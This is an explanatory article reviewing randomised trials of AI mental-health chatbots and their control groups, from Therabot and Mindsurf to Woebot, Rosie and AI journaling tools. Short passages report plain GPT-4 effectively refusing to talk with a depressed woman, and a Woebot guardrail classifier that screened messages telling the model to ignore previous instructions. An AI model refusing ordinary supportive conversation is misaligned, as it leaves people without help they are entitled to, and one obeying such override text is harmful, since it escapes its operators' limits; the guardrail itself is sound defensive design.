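Therabot is a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began work on it in 2019. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, describes two early versions that worked badly. One was trained on conversations from online peer-support groups, and when the researchers told it they were depressed, it replied that it wanted its life to be over. Another was trained on transcripts of educational therapy videos. It gave replies such as "Mm hmm, go on", and by about the fifth exchange it usually traced the problem to a parent.

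The team then wrote its own training dialogues, which paired invented situations with suitable replies. This took more than 100 people three years. The dialogues followed CBT, and the experts who worked on them included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. The team used the dialogues to fine-tune existing language models, although Valley News (2026) reports that it trained its model "from scratch".

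Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published the trial in March 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Each had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted the Therabot group to use it every day for the first four weeks, and the group kept access without prompts for another four. The waiting group filled in the same questionnaires and got Therabot after week eight.

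The participants qualified by questionnaire, although Dartmouth's publicity describes them as "diagnosed". ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the PHQ-9 for depression, the GAD-Q-IV (a different scale from the GAD-7) for anxiety and a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or psychosis.

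The table gives the average fall in symptom scores since the start. The three scales have different lengths, so points can be compared only within a condition.

| Condition | Time | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |
| Anxiety (GAD-Q-IV) | 4 weeks | 2.32 | 0.13 | 2.19 |
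| Anxiety (GAD-Q-IV) | 8 weeks | 3.18 | 1.11 | 2.07 |
| Eating disorder risk (weight concerns) | 4 weeks | 9.83 | 1.66 | 8.17 |
| Eating disorder risk (weight concerns) | 8 weeks | 10.23 | 3.70 | 6.53 |

Every difference favoured Therabot and was statistically significant. The paper reports effect sizes from 0.63 to 0.90, usually considered medium to large. These are on the high side. Dividing the differences in the table by the spread of people's changes gives only about 0.45 to 0.6, so the paper must have standardised them another way. The differences in points are easier to interpret. A difference of 3.5 to 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 is about the size of the change that patients in the study by Bauer-Staeb and colleagues noticed in themselves.

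The trial's best-known figures come from Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, which led with average falls of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These are before-and-after figures for the Therabot group alone. If that group's 7.93-point fall in depression score was 51%, its starting score was about 15.5. The waiting group's score fell by 4.22 points, more than half as much, which is about 27% if that group started at a similar level. Only the remaining 24 percentage points or so can be attributed to having Therabot.

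The waiting group improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks without a chatbot, almost as much as Ash's users, who improved by roughly 4.6 points in ten weeks. An improvement of about that size can therefore occur without a chatbot, but because the samples differ, this doesn't show that Ash is useless.

According to Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, 95% of the people offered Therabot tried it, and they averaged 260 messages and 6.18 hours of use. They rated their therapeutic alliance with it at an average of 3.59 on a scale of 1 to 5, similar to outpatients' ratings of human therapists. Staff monitored the conversations and sometimes stepped in, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot.

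Some coverage went well beyond this. MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) reported that well-trained bots can deliver therapy at least as effectively as human clinicians. Jacobson himself called the results comparable to those of "gold-standard" cognitive therapy. No participant was assigned to a therapist, so the comparison relies on results from other trials, which had different patients and control groups.

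Therabot is still available only in research studies. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that several trials in clinical settings are either finishing or about to start, and that Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to eventually bring the chatbot into use. The announcement does not describe the trials' comparison groups. Heinz has talked about patients using the chatbot between appointments, for example to get through an exercise set by their therapist. Jacobson has said he would like to see it compared directly with human therapists.

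### How a waiting list can exaggerate a benefit

Natural recovery and regression to the mean affect both groups in a randomised trial, so they cancel out. A waiting list can still bias the comparison, because being told to wait can itself change how people do.

Suppose the student who failed an exam signs up for a trial of a therapy chatbot and is told to wait eight weeks. They may be disappointed, and they may put off seeing a counsellor or trying another app because they expect help soon. A classmate in the other group gets daily messages from the new chatbot and expects to feel better. The difference between them after eight weeks includes the effects of the classmate's expectations and the first student's delay in seeking other help, as well as any benefit from the conversations.

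Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge directly tested the effect of being put on a waiting list in their 2013 paper, *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control design*. They gave the same brief self-help material to 185 problem drinkers, telling half that this was the intervention and half that they were on a waiting list for it. The drinkers who thought they were waiting cut down less. The study was small and looked at drinking rather than depression, but it is one of the few that isolate the effect of which trial group people believe they are in.

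For depression, the evidence is less direct. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa, Noma and colleagues, 2014) pooled 49 trials of CBT. A nocebo is a harmful counterpart of a placebo. People on waiting lists were less likely to improve substantially than people assigned to no treatment with no promise of it later. Much of that comparison is between people in different trials, so differences between the patients could explain some of the gap.

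App trials show a similar pattern. In *The efficacy of smartphone-based mental health interventions for depressive symptoms* (2017), Firth, Torous and colleagues pooled 18 trials and found an effect of g = 0.56 against inactive controls such as waiting lists, but 0.22 against active ones. The pooled ADHD trials described earlier showed an even steeper drop. These gaps may reflect more than waiting-list bias, because active controls may also help people, which would shrink the measured effect.

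Nobody knows how much of Therabot's 3.5-point advantage comes from the waiting group's disappointment. That group's depression still improved, so disappointment may have slowed natural recovery but can't have cancelled it out. Its anxiety score barely changed in four weeks, which is a little odd for people chosen because their scores were high. Disappointment could explain this, or the anxiety questionnaire may be slow to detect change.

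### When no treatment is the right comparison

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told The New York Times that the Therabot trial did not show whether ChatGPT or even a game of Tetris would have helped as much. Jacobson replied that the comparison with no treatment was "reasonable enough", because most people with mental health conditions are not in treatment.

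Torous wants to know whether the therapy in Therabot has any effect, which a comparison with a waiting list can't establish, while Jacobson is thinking about people who would otherwise get no help. According to Dartmouth, the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, and almost three-quarters of the Therabot group had no other treatment at the time. If a health service can offer such people only a chatbot or nothing, the whole difference between the Therabot and waiting-list groups matters, including any part that comes from hope or attention, because patients still feel better.

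This argument supports comparing chatbots with no treatment more strongly than comparing them with a waiting list. People on a waiting list may be disappointed at having to wait, and may put off seeking other help until they get the chatbot. People who have never heard of the trial do neither, so if waiting makes people worse, the trial overstates what people outside it would gain from the chatbot. The argument also covers only benefits that people experience. If expecting to improve changes how people fill in a form but not how they sleep, the health service is paying for no benefit.

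Researchers still have practical reasons for choosing a waiting list. Few people would sign up for months of questionnaires in return for nothing, and many ethics committees prefer that everyone eventually gets the treatment. One alternative is to promise the control group only a small payment. Another is to record what other help each group seeks during the trial, as a large trial in Mexico did.

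### A large trial in Mexico

Mindsurf is a commercial Spanish-language app based on CBT, with a mood diary, self-assessment questionnaires, audio and guided exercises, and a chatbot. BiotechHunter's *Evaluating the Impacts of a Well-Being Mobile App in Mexico*, a copy of the trial's registration, confirms that large language models power the chatbot. The chatbot talks with users about their problems, drawing its answers from a library of psychological texts, and sends them to relevant exercises. Users spent most of their time in the app on conversations and exercises. The trial tested the app as a whole, so it cannot show what the chatbot contributed.

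Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, recruited 1,964 women through Facebook and Instagram between April and May 2025. The women were 18 to 50 years old, had no graduate education, had household incomes below a set limit and reported at least mild distress. The researchers randomly assigned 983 of them to get free access to the app. The other 981 got it after six months, so the comparison group was again a waiting list. The researchers are economists who declare no conflicts of interest, and The Agency Fund, a charitable funder, supported the work.

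The table shows how much better the app group did than the waiting group, and what share of the app group was still using the app at about the same time.

| Outcome (range) | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, PHQ-8 (0–24) | 1.7 lower | 1.6 lower | 1.5 lower |
| Anxiety, GAD-7 (0–21) | 1.0 lower | 1.0 lower | 1.0 lower |
| Stress, PSS-4 (0–16) | 0.6 lower | 0.8 lower | 0.4 lower |
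| Well-being, WHO-5 (0–100) | 5.5 higher | 5.7 higher | 4.6 higher |
| All four combined, in standard deviations | 0.31 better | 0.32 better | 0.25 better |
| Used the app that week | 56% | 36% | 10% |

This trial had nearly 2,000 participants, so its estimates are far more precise than Therabot's. They are also smaller. Angelucci and colleagues describe the two effects on depression as similar because they put Therabot's at 1.5 points, but the four-week difference in the Therabot trial was 3.5. A gain of 5 points on the WHO-5 is about half of what people usually count as noticeable. Even so, averaged over the three surveys, 50% of the app group had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the waiting group. Severe depression was also less common in the app group. Before the results came out, the researchers asked economists and mental health experts to predict them, and the experts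 expected less than half the benefit that the trial found.

The gains lasted much longer than people's use of the app. At three months, the researchers randomly split the app group in two. Half kept full access and half kept only the mood diary. By month six, the women with extended access had used the app for 68 minutes more than the others but did no better on any mental health measure. The researchers think that people learned habits early on, such as breathing exercises and a regular bedtime, and kept them up. The app group did report more of these practices. But people may also give rosier answers after receiving a free app, and that tendency could outlast their use of it. The waiting group still did not have the app at month six.

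The researchers checked whether the women were trying to please them. Effects were no larger among women who tended to give socially approved answers, or among a random subset whom the researchers told about the main hypothesis, which makes this explanation less likely. The researchers also point to outcomes that are harder to fake, but these are less convincing because the women reported their own bedtimes and waking times, and their reaction times on a computer task improved only at one month. None of the checks addresses disappointment in the waiting group.

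The trial measured help-seeking, but the result is ambiguous. In an average month, about 15% of the waiting group saw a psychologist or other therapist, compared with about 20% of the app group. By month six the gap had grown to nearly 8 percentage points. The authors conclude that the app encouraged people to seek therapy, perhaps by making their symptoms more manageable. Another possibility is that some women in the waiting group put off therapy because they would be getting the app later, as critics of waiting lists would predict. Either way, the authors estimate that the extra therapy accounted for at most 5% of the effect on mental health at two months, and less at the other surveys.

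For women like these, the case for comparing the app with no treatment is strong. Mexico has about one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, against 16 in the United States, and the app costs about a dollar per user per month at scale. But the participants had clicked on an advertisement about emotional well-being, completed several surveys and signed a pledge to stay in the study, so they were probably more motivated than most people to whom a health ministry would offer an app. The paper suggests repeating the trial in other groups with high needs, such as pregnant women. But *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports that a chatbot did not help with either condition in women around the time of childbirth.

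## Which part of a chatbot produces the benefit

A comparison with a waiting list tests everything in an app at once. Suppose the student who failed an exam feels better after three weeks with a therapy chatbot. The app asked how they were every other evening, and that attention may have helped, as may their expectation that something described as therapy would work. The chatbot also gave them an exercise to do, and it answered when they typed, which a leaflet can't do. A language model wrote the answers, but a script might have been enough. If attention and expectation produced the benefit, a cheap scripted program could probably work as well. If the exercise produced it, developers should focus on the therapy.

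Researchers try to separate the effects of these parts by giving some of them to the comparison group too. In the table, "yes" means that both groups get the part, so it can't explain a difference between them.

| What the comparison group gets | Attention | Expectation of help | Therapeutic content | Conversation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires only, or a waiting list | No | No | No | No | No |
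| A book or e-book | Partly | Partly | Sometimes | No | No |
| A general assistant such as ChatGPT | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Often |
| A rule-based version of the same chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same model without special instructions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| A sham chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A study can also keep the therapy the same and change how people receive it. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025), a language model led 26 people through CBT exercises over two weeks, 14 with a robot and 12 with a chatbot. The analysis covered what people wrote in the sessions, so it measures engagement more than mood.

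### ChatMind against ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* tested ChatMind, a solution-focused chatbot built on a generative model with prompts and some additional software. In each session, ChatMind asks what the problem is and what the person hopes for, then helps them find a small step they could take. The trial ran in two waves between November 2024 and early 2025 and assigned 44 adults to ChatMind, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to questionnaires only.

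The ChatMind group had three sessions a week for three weeks, each roughly 10 or 30 minutes long. The ChatGPT group had to use the ordinary app three times a week for at least 10 minutes, talking about whatever was bothering them as if it were a therapy chatbot. The third group had to avoid using any chatbot for psychological help. Nobody in the trial was in psychiatric treatment. The researchers recruited partly through VOS, a well-being app from ChatMind's parent company, and participants viewed AI favourably on average.

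In the table, positive numbers mean that the first-named group did better. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | ChatMind against questionnaires only | ChatGPT against questionnaires only | ChatMind against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |
| Depression severity and impairment (ODSIS) | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) |
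| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

On the PHQ-9, the ChatMind group improved by 2.7 points more than the questionnaire group, and the ChatGPT group by 2.5 points more. No other difference was significant.

The evidence for those two benefits is weaker than it looks. ChatMind's advantage remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046), but only because the researchers used one-tailed tests. With two-tailed tests, the corrected figure would be about 0.09. The comparison of ChatGPT with questionnaires was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple tests. The questionnaire group was also effectively a waiting list, since everyone got access to ChatMind after the three weeks, and this may have exaggerated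 both benefits.

It is tempting to conclude from the last column that a therapy chatbot is no better than ChatGPT. But the trial was much too small to establish that. With groups of 44 and 60, the standard error of d is roughly

√(1/44 + 1/60) ≈ 0.20,

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, about 0.39, on either side of the estimate. So even if the two groups had improved by exactly the same amount, the true difference could plausibly be 0.39 in favour of either chatbot. That is most of the benefit that either showed over questionnaires. In points, the published interval runs from ChatMind being 2.6 points better on the PHQ-9 to its being 2.2 points worse.

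The researchers had planned for 80% power to detect an effect of d = 1.24, which required only 16 people per group. They took this figure from a trial of solution-focused therapy delivered by humans. An effect that size would be very large even against a waiting list, and it is implausible between two chatbots that both hold a sympathetic conversation. With the number of people they eventually recruited, and no adjustment for starting scores, they had 80% power only for a difference of about 0.56 or larger. They describe the study as a pilot and say that power was not a priority. That is reasonable for a pilot, but it means that finding no difference is only weak evidence that none exists.

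To show that two chatbots are about equally good, researchers would first have to choose the largest difference they would ignore. If they chose 0.2 standard deviations and the chatbots were equally effective, they would need roughly 430 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is smaller than that.

Even if a larger trial found that ChatMind and ChatGPT worked equally well, it wouldn't show why. Attention and expectation might produce the whole benefit, or ChatGPT, which was trained on a great deal of writing about therapy, might provide enough therapy when someone asks for help with a problem. ChatMind could also be the better therapy but have produced the same benefit because people used it less, since 39% of its group completed every session, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

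Experts interviewed for *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) used the term "active ingredients" for the mechanisms that deliver such a tool's promised benefit. They regarded tools with no stated ingredient as risky, and gave the use of ordinary ChatGPT to de-stress as an example. It is reasonable to expect makers to state the ingredient, but whether it adds anything has to be tested, and the ChatMind trial does little to settle that.

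### One model with two sets of instructions

A cleaner way to test the instructions is to give both chatbot groups the same language model. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) did this with 60 Afghan women who reported moderate to poor well-being. Twenty talked for an hour to GPT-4 with no special instructions. Another 20 talked to GPT-4 instructed to listen supportively, use simple and kind language, avoid judging and not press for painful memories. The other 20 were on a waiting list. All 60 filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (scored from 0 to 42) at the start and a week after the chat.

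The average score fell by 2.6 points with the supportive listener but rose by 3.2 with plain GPT-4 and by 1.7 on the waiting list. The gap of nearly 6 points between the two chatbots is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the supportive group started 2.3 points higher and so had more room to improve. The paper also describes a significant worsening with plain GPT-4 and suggests that its lack of empathy may have contributed. This is doubtful because the waiting group also got worse, and the 1.5-point difference between those two groups had an interval of roughly −2 to 5, which includes zero.

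The instructions contained no therapeutic exercise, so the result, if it holds up, suggests that the benefit came from how the chatbot talked to people. The paper's sample replies make this plausible. When a woman wrote that she felt depressed, the supportive listener sympathised, suggested professional help and offered to keep talking. Plain GPT-4 replied, "I'm unable to provide the help that you need", and recommended a professional or someone she trusted, which is effectively a refusal in a country with about 0.3 psychologists per 100,000 people.

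"ChatGPT" as a comparison can mean very different things. Plain GPT-4 had no measurable effect on the Afghan women in January 2024, while the people who talked to ChatGPT in the ChatMind trial a year later improved. The two trials also differed in their participants, questionnaires and number of conversations. The Afghan trial had 20 women per group, so its result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

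### A generative and a rule-based Woebot

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Woebot that offered the same therapy but produced their replies differently. The researchers, who worked at Woebot Health, randomly assigned 160 American adults to a generative version (81 people) or a rule-based one (79) for two weeks in autumn 2023. Both versions were called Woebot and offered thought-challenging and a gratitude journal.

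The company mainly wanted to know whether its guardrails worked, meaning the checks that stop unsuitable text from reaching the model or the user. One classifier checked each message for signs of danger and kept flagged messages away from the language model. Another caught off-topic input, such as gibberish or an order to ignore previous instructions. The company also prompted the model not to diagnose or give medical advice, and the software checked each reply for banned words before displaying it.

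After the trial, the team read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke its rules. If the replies were independent, zero failures in 2,207 would put the true failure rate below about 0.14%, with 95% confidence. They weren't quite independent, since they went to only 81 people. The team also noted four odd replies. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written a little Spanish. The fourth told someone who felt hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories."

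| Measure | Generative | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8–32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with Woebot at the end (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Woebot summarised the user's problem correctly, according to the user | 98% | 69% |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Exchanges per person | 267 | 342 |

The generative version interpreted users' messages correctly far more often, but users didn't like it any better. Perhaps they forgave the scripted version's mistakes, or perhaps they cared more about the daily check-in and the exercise. Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version may have needed fewer exchanges because it was more efficient. Users of the scripted version may also have spent some exchanges correcting it.

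The researchers did not report whether anyone became less depressed or anxious, and they did not size the trial to detect differences between the groups, so it can't show whether a language model makes a therapy chatbot more effective. It does show that a tightly restricted model can replace parts of a script for two weeks without an obvious loss of safety or user goodwill. The 2,207 clean replies don't show how a general assistant would behave when people can write whatever they like to the model.

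### Rosie, a chatbot without therapy

Rosie, the chatbot that failed to help women around the time of childbirth, answers questions about pregnancy and babies but does not provide psychotherapy. *A chatbot providing health information for mothers*, a copy of the trial's registration, calls it an educational tool. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) describes the Spanish version, which searches a library of vetted medical sources for relevant passages and uses a language model to write an answer from the best ten. The developers hoped that mothers who could get reliable answers would worry less.

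*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes the main trial, published in *JAMA Network Open*. The trial enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got the chatbot, Rosie, and half got a children's book every month. After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7 (interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 (−1.05 to 0.59). The trial also found no benefit for sleep, emergency visits, postpartum check-ups or contraception.

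These intervals are narrow enough to rule out an average benefit of much more than 1 point on either scale, whereas ChatMind could have been better or worse than ChatGPT by more than 2 points. But the participants had little room to improve. Their median scores at the start were 2 on the GAD-7 and 3 on the PHQ-9, so at least half of them could not have dropped by more than 3 points on the PHQ-9 even if every symptom had vanished. Moderate to severe depression, which matters more, was 1.28 times as common in the Rosie group, but the interval was wide, from 0.70 to 2.36.

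The trial called the books an active control, but *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions* reserves that term for an existing treatment that works, which board books are not. Norell and colleagues explain that in the Spanish pilot the books were meant to give the comparison group some of the sense of support that comes from being in a study. The books did not match Rosie's conversation, tailored answers or payments. In the main trial, Rosie's users earned 50 cents per question, up to $45, so the 98% who asked something did not necessarily find it useful. Book recipients could also contact the study's staff, and Gallagher reports that the investigators think this control may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

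People who used Rosie more had anxiety scores 1.6 points higher. Usage was not randomly assigned, and anxious parents presumably have more questions. Among people who were pregnant when they joined, those who had Rosie also reported 40% more complications, but the difference did not appear in the analyses that followed them over time. The investigators list chance and greater awareness of symptoms among the possible reasons.

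The smaller Spanish pilot, with 30 mothers, could easily have given a more favorable impression of Rosie. Anxiety fell by 2 points in the Rosie group (p = 0.02), and perceived stress also fell, but neither change differed significantly from the change in the book group.

Rosie's failure is evidence against the idea that any conversation with a language model will lift people's mood. It is only weak evidence against therapy chatbots, because Rosie offered no therapy and most of its users weren't distressed. Luettgau and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They found that talking to GPT-4o about a problem helped no more than talking to it about a hobby.

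### What a sham chatbot would have to do

A dummy pill looks like the drug but lacks its active chemical. *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023) describes the software equivalent as a copy of a digital treatment's design, components and duration without its active part. This is feasible for some apps. *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder* tested a sham with the same interface as the real app. All but one participant believed it was an active treatment, and their depression and quality of life did not change significantly. The developers took these results as a sign that the sham was a usable control.

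It is harder to decide what to leave out of a sham chatbot. For the student who failed an exam, the sham might have the same name, look, reminders and friendly tone as the real one. It could say that failing an exam hurts and ask how the rest of the week went, but it would never ask for evidence against "I'm not cut out for this" or help plan a next step. If students with the real chatbot then did better, the exercise of questioning the thought and planning a next step would explain the difference.

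If people using the real chatbot did no better than those using the sham, the real chatbot might not help, or the sham might help too. Some therapists regard being listened to as a treatment, so a sham that seems to listen could hide the real chatbot's benefit. A duller sham avoids this but brings back the earlier problem of bored users expecting little and dropping out. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) describe both errors in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*. They suspect that many trials of these chatbots use poorly matched controls, and they have published a plan for a review to find out. The review has no results yet.

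A sham chatbot is also harder to keep inactive than a placebo pill. If it runs on a language model, it may start offering CBT without being asked when a user sounds upset. Researchers would have to read the sham's conversations, or a good sample of them, and report how often it offered therapy.

A placebo chatbot can also be restricted to non-personal topics. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* discusses a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which some participants had personal conversations with a chatbot, some had non-personal ones and some could talk about anything. It argues that the non-personal group makes a better placebo than the open-ended one, where people could still bring up their private lives. This works well for volunteers who have no particular complaint, but someone who signed up for help with depression would soon notice that the chatbot discussed only unrelated topics,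 such as cooking, and could guess that it was the placebo.

Druart and colleagues also distinguish the placebo response from the placebo effect, though people often call both the placebo effect. The placebo response is all the change that follows a sham, including natural recovery, while the placebo effect is only the part that comes from mechanisms such as expectation. To measure that part, a trial needs an untreated group as well as a sham group. The ChatMind trial had both alongside its treatment group, with ChatGPT as the sham, but ChatGPT is a poor sham because it could still give therapy.

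### Whether people can be kept from knowing

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which group they are in. Norell and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible when one group gets a chatbot and the other gets a book. In the ChatMind trial, everyone knew their group, and the researchers who analysed the data knew the groups too, although colleagues reviewed their code.

Blinding can work when a trial compares two chatbots. In the Woebot trial, neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which version. When participants were asked at the end which version they thought they had used, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rule-based group were right. If everyone had to choose one of the two, then 66% of each group guessed "generative", which suggests that participants couldn't tell which version they had. About half of all guesses were correct, as expected by chance.

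Using Woebot for both versions helped keep participants' expectations similar. Participants who have to download ChatGPT know what it is, and may expect less of it than of something called AI therapy. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving both programs the same plain interface, as Sahab and colleagues did with their two versions of GPT-4, both named "ChatBot".

The timing of the question also matters. People who feel better at the end of a trial may conclude that they had the real treatment, so a correct guess can result from the benefit rather than cause it. Asking after the first few sessions, before much has changed, gives a better idea of whether people could tell which treatment they were getting. Researchers can also ask then how much each person expects to improve, which would show whether the two groups started with similar expectations.

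### After the model has changed

By the time a chatbot trial is published, the program it tested is usually several versions old. Generative Woebot ran mostly on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The trial finished in November 2023, and the paper came out in May 2025. In the ChatMind trial, the ChatGPT group mostly talked to GPT-4o, and the app switched them to a smaller model whenever they reached the free message limit. That paper came out in April 2026, more than a year after the last conversations.

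How much a change of model matters depends on which part of the chatbot produced the benefit. Benefits from attention and expectation should survive if the new model is as pleasant to talk to. Benefits from the exercises may not, because models differ in how they handle them. Suhas and colleagues found that one model's completion rate for thought-challenging dropped sharply on harsher material. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a study of three versions of ChatGPT, all of which often gave inappropriate replies. GPT-5 did better than the free version that most people used, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

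Comparisons between two chatbots go out of date faster than comparisons with no treatment, because both chatbots change. If ChatMind and ChatGPT were equal in early 2025, a later ChatGPT might be ahead, or ChatMind might have gained more from moving to a better model. The finding that women using Mindsurf improved more than women on a waiting list is less affected, because only the chatbot changes.

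Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the model. Spanish Rosie used Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, on a university server, so the team could in principle run the same version years later. Companies that depend on another firm's model can't do this. They could at least publish the model's exact name and their instructions to it, run the old and new versions on the same test messages, and have clinicians compare the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

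That would catch a new model that refuses to discuss depression, but it wouldn't show how people feel after a month. To measure that, a company would have to randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare their scores before switching everyone over. It would need the same 430 or so people per version to rule out a difference larger than 0.2, which is a lot for a university pilot but not many for a popular app.

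## AI journaling compared with ordinary journaling

Writing in a notebook costs almost nothing and may help on its own. An AI journaling tool therefore has to help more than ordinary journaling does, which is a harder test than outperforming a waiting list. How much the tool can add depends on how much ordinary journaling helps, and why.

### What writing does without AI

Research on writing as a treatment began with *Confronting a Traumatic Event* (1986), by the psychologists James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall. According to the review *Research on Expressive Writing in Psychology*, they randomly assigned 46 healthy undergraduates to write for 15 minutes a day on four consecutive days. One group wrote about trivial subjects. The others wrote about a traumatic event, some giving only the facts, some only their feelings and some both. Over the next six months, the students who had covered both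 made fewer visits to the health centre. The review also reports that their mood improved, but Pennebaker and Beall reported that these students felt relatively worse and had higher blood pressure straight after the sessions.

Psychologists call this method expressive writing. People are usually asked to write for several short sessions about their deepest thoughts and feelings on a difficult experience. There are competing explanations of why this might help. Keeping a painful secret may be stressful, and writing it down may bring relief. Returning to the memory repeatedly may make it less upsetting. Or writing may turn jumbled impressions into a story the person can understand. Pennebaker's later work fits the last explanation best, since the people who gained most tended to start with disorganised accounts that became coherent over the sessions.

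Other exercises direct attention to good things. In positive-affect journaling, people write about pleasant experiences or hopes. In a small trial by Smyth and colleagues (2018), 35 medical patients with raised anxiety were asked to do this for 15 minutes three days a week. After a month, they were less distressed than 35 patients who got only their usual care. Gratitude writing is a narrower exercise in which people list things they are thankful for or write a letter to someone who has helped them. The idea is that describing why something matters keeps it in mind for longer.

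The average benefits of expressive writing are small. Joanne Frattaroli's *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (2006) combined 146 randomised studies and found an effect equivalent to d = 0.15. *Effectiveness of online expressive writing in reducing psychological distress* cites five other pooled analyses that found little or no benefit to mental health. A later pooled analysis, Guo's *The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing* (2023), found an effect of 0.12 on depression, anxiety and stress, which appeared at follow-up but not immediately after the writing.

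Results also vary a good deal between studies, as Lee, Kim and Lim (2023) note in *Do expressive writing interventions have positive effects on Koreans?* Differences in instructions and engagement may explain some of this variation. Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, found better outcomes when the instructions encouraged people to accept their emotions and when the writers were more engaged.

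The measured effect of gratitude exercises depends heavily on what they are compared with. *Thankful for the little things* (Davis, Choe and colleagues, 2016) found an effect on well-being of d = 0.31 compared with only filling in questionnaires, and 0.17 compared with doing another activity. Compared with other exercises meant to improve well-being, the difference was −0.03. An AI version of gratitude writing could therefore easily show a benefit over a waiting list even if the AI contributed nothing.

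### Where AI comes in

People who like the idea of a journal often don't keep one. Five students interviewed for Nepal, Pillai and colleagues' *MindScape Study* (2024) mentioned not knowing what to write, lacking time and having irregular habits. Developers tried to help with software before language models were common. In *Jo* (2019), Li, Halevy and colleagues had 39 people test an app that labelled each entry with values such as family or learning and suggested similar activities. Early users ran out of things to write about, so the developers added random questions, such as what had made the person laugh that day.

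A language model can tailor the help to the person. The table shows how it might do this for the student who failed an exam.

| Type of help | What the student might see | What the student still does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt drawn from phone data | "You've slept less this week and spent more time in the library. How has that felt?" | All the writing |
| Follow-up question | "What would you say to a friend who had failed?" | All the writing |
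| Reply | A sympathetic answer, then another question | Short messages in a conversation |
| Suggested sentence | After "When I saw the mark, I felt", the words "ashamed to tell my parents" | Accepts, edits or ignores the words |
| Summary | "You wrote mostly about letting people down." | All the writing, but less of the sorting afterwards |

If journaling works by getting people to write regularly, all of these could help. If it works through the effort of finding their own words, a good question might strengthen the effect, while a ready-made sentence might weaken it. For example, a student who accepts the suggestion "ashamed to tell my parents" may never realize that they were mostly angry with themselves.

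### MindScape and prompts from phone data

MindScape is an Android app from Dartmouth College that tracks sleep, movement, location, conversations and phone use. GPT-4 turns a summary of these data into a prompt for an evening journal entry. For instance, users who have seen less of other people lately may be told so and asked whom they could get back in touch with. The app also sends users four brief comments a day about what they have been doing, which they answer with a thumbs up or down.

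Nepal and colleagues tested AI journaling on 20 students, 11 of whom already kept a journal. For the first six weeks, the students got prompts based on their own data, and for the last two they all got the same open question about what was on their mind. The researchers didn't randomise the students, explaining that the sample was too small for a full trial.

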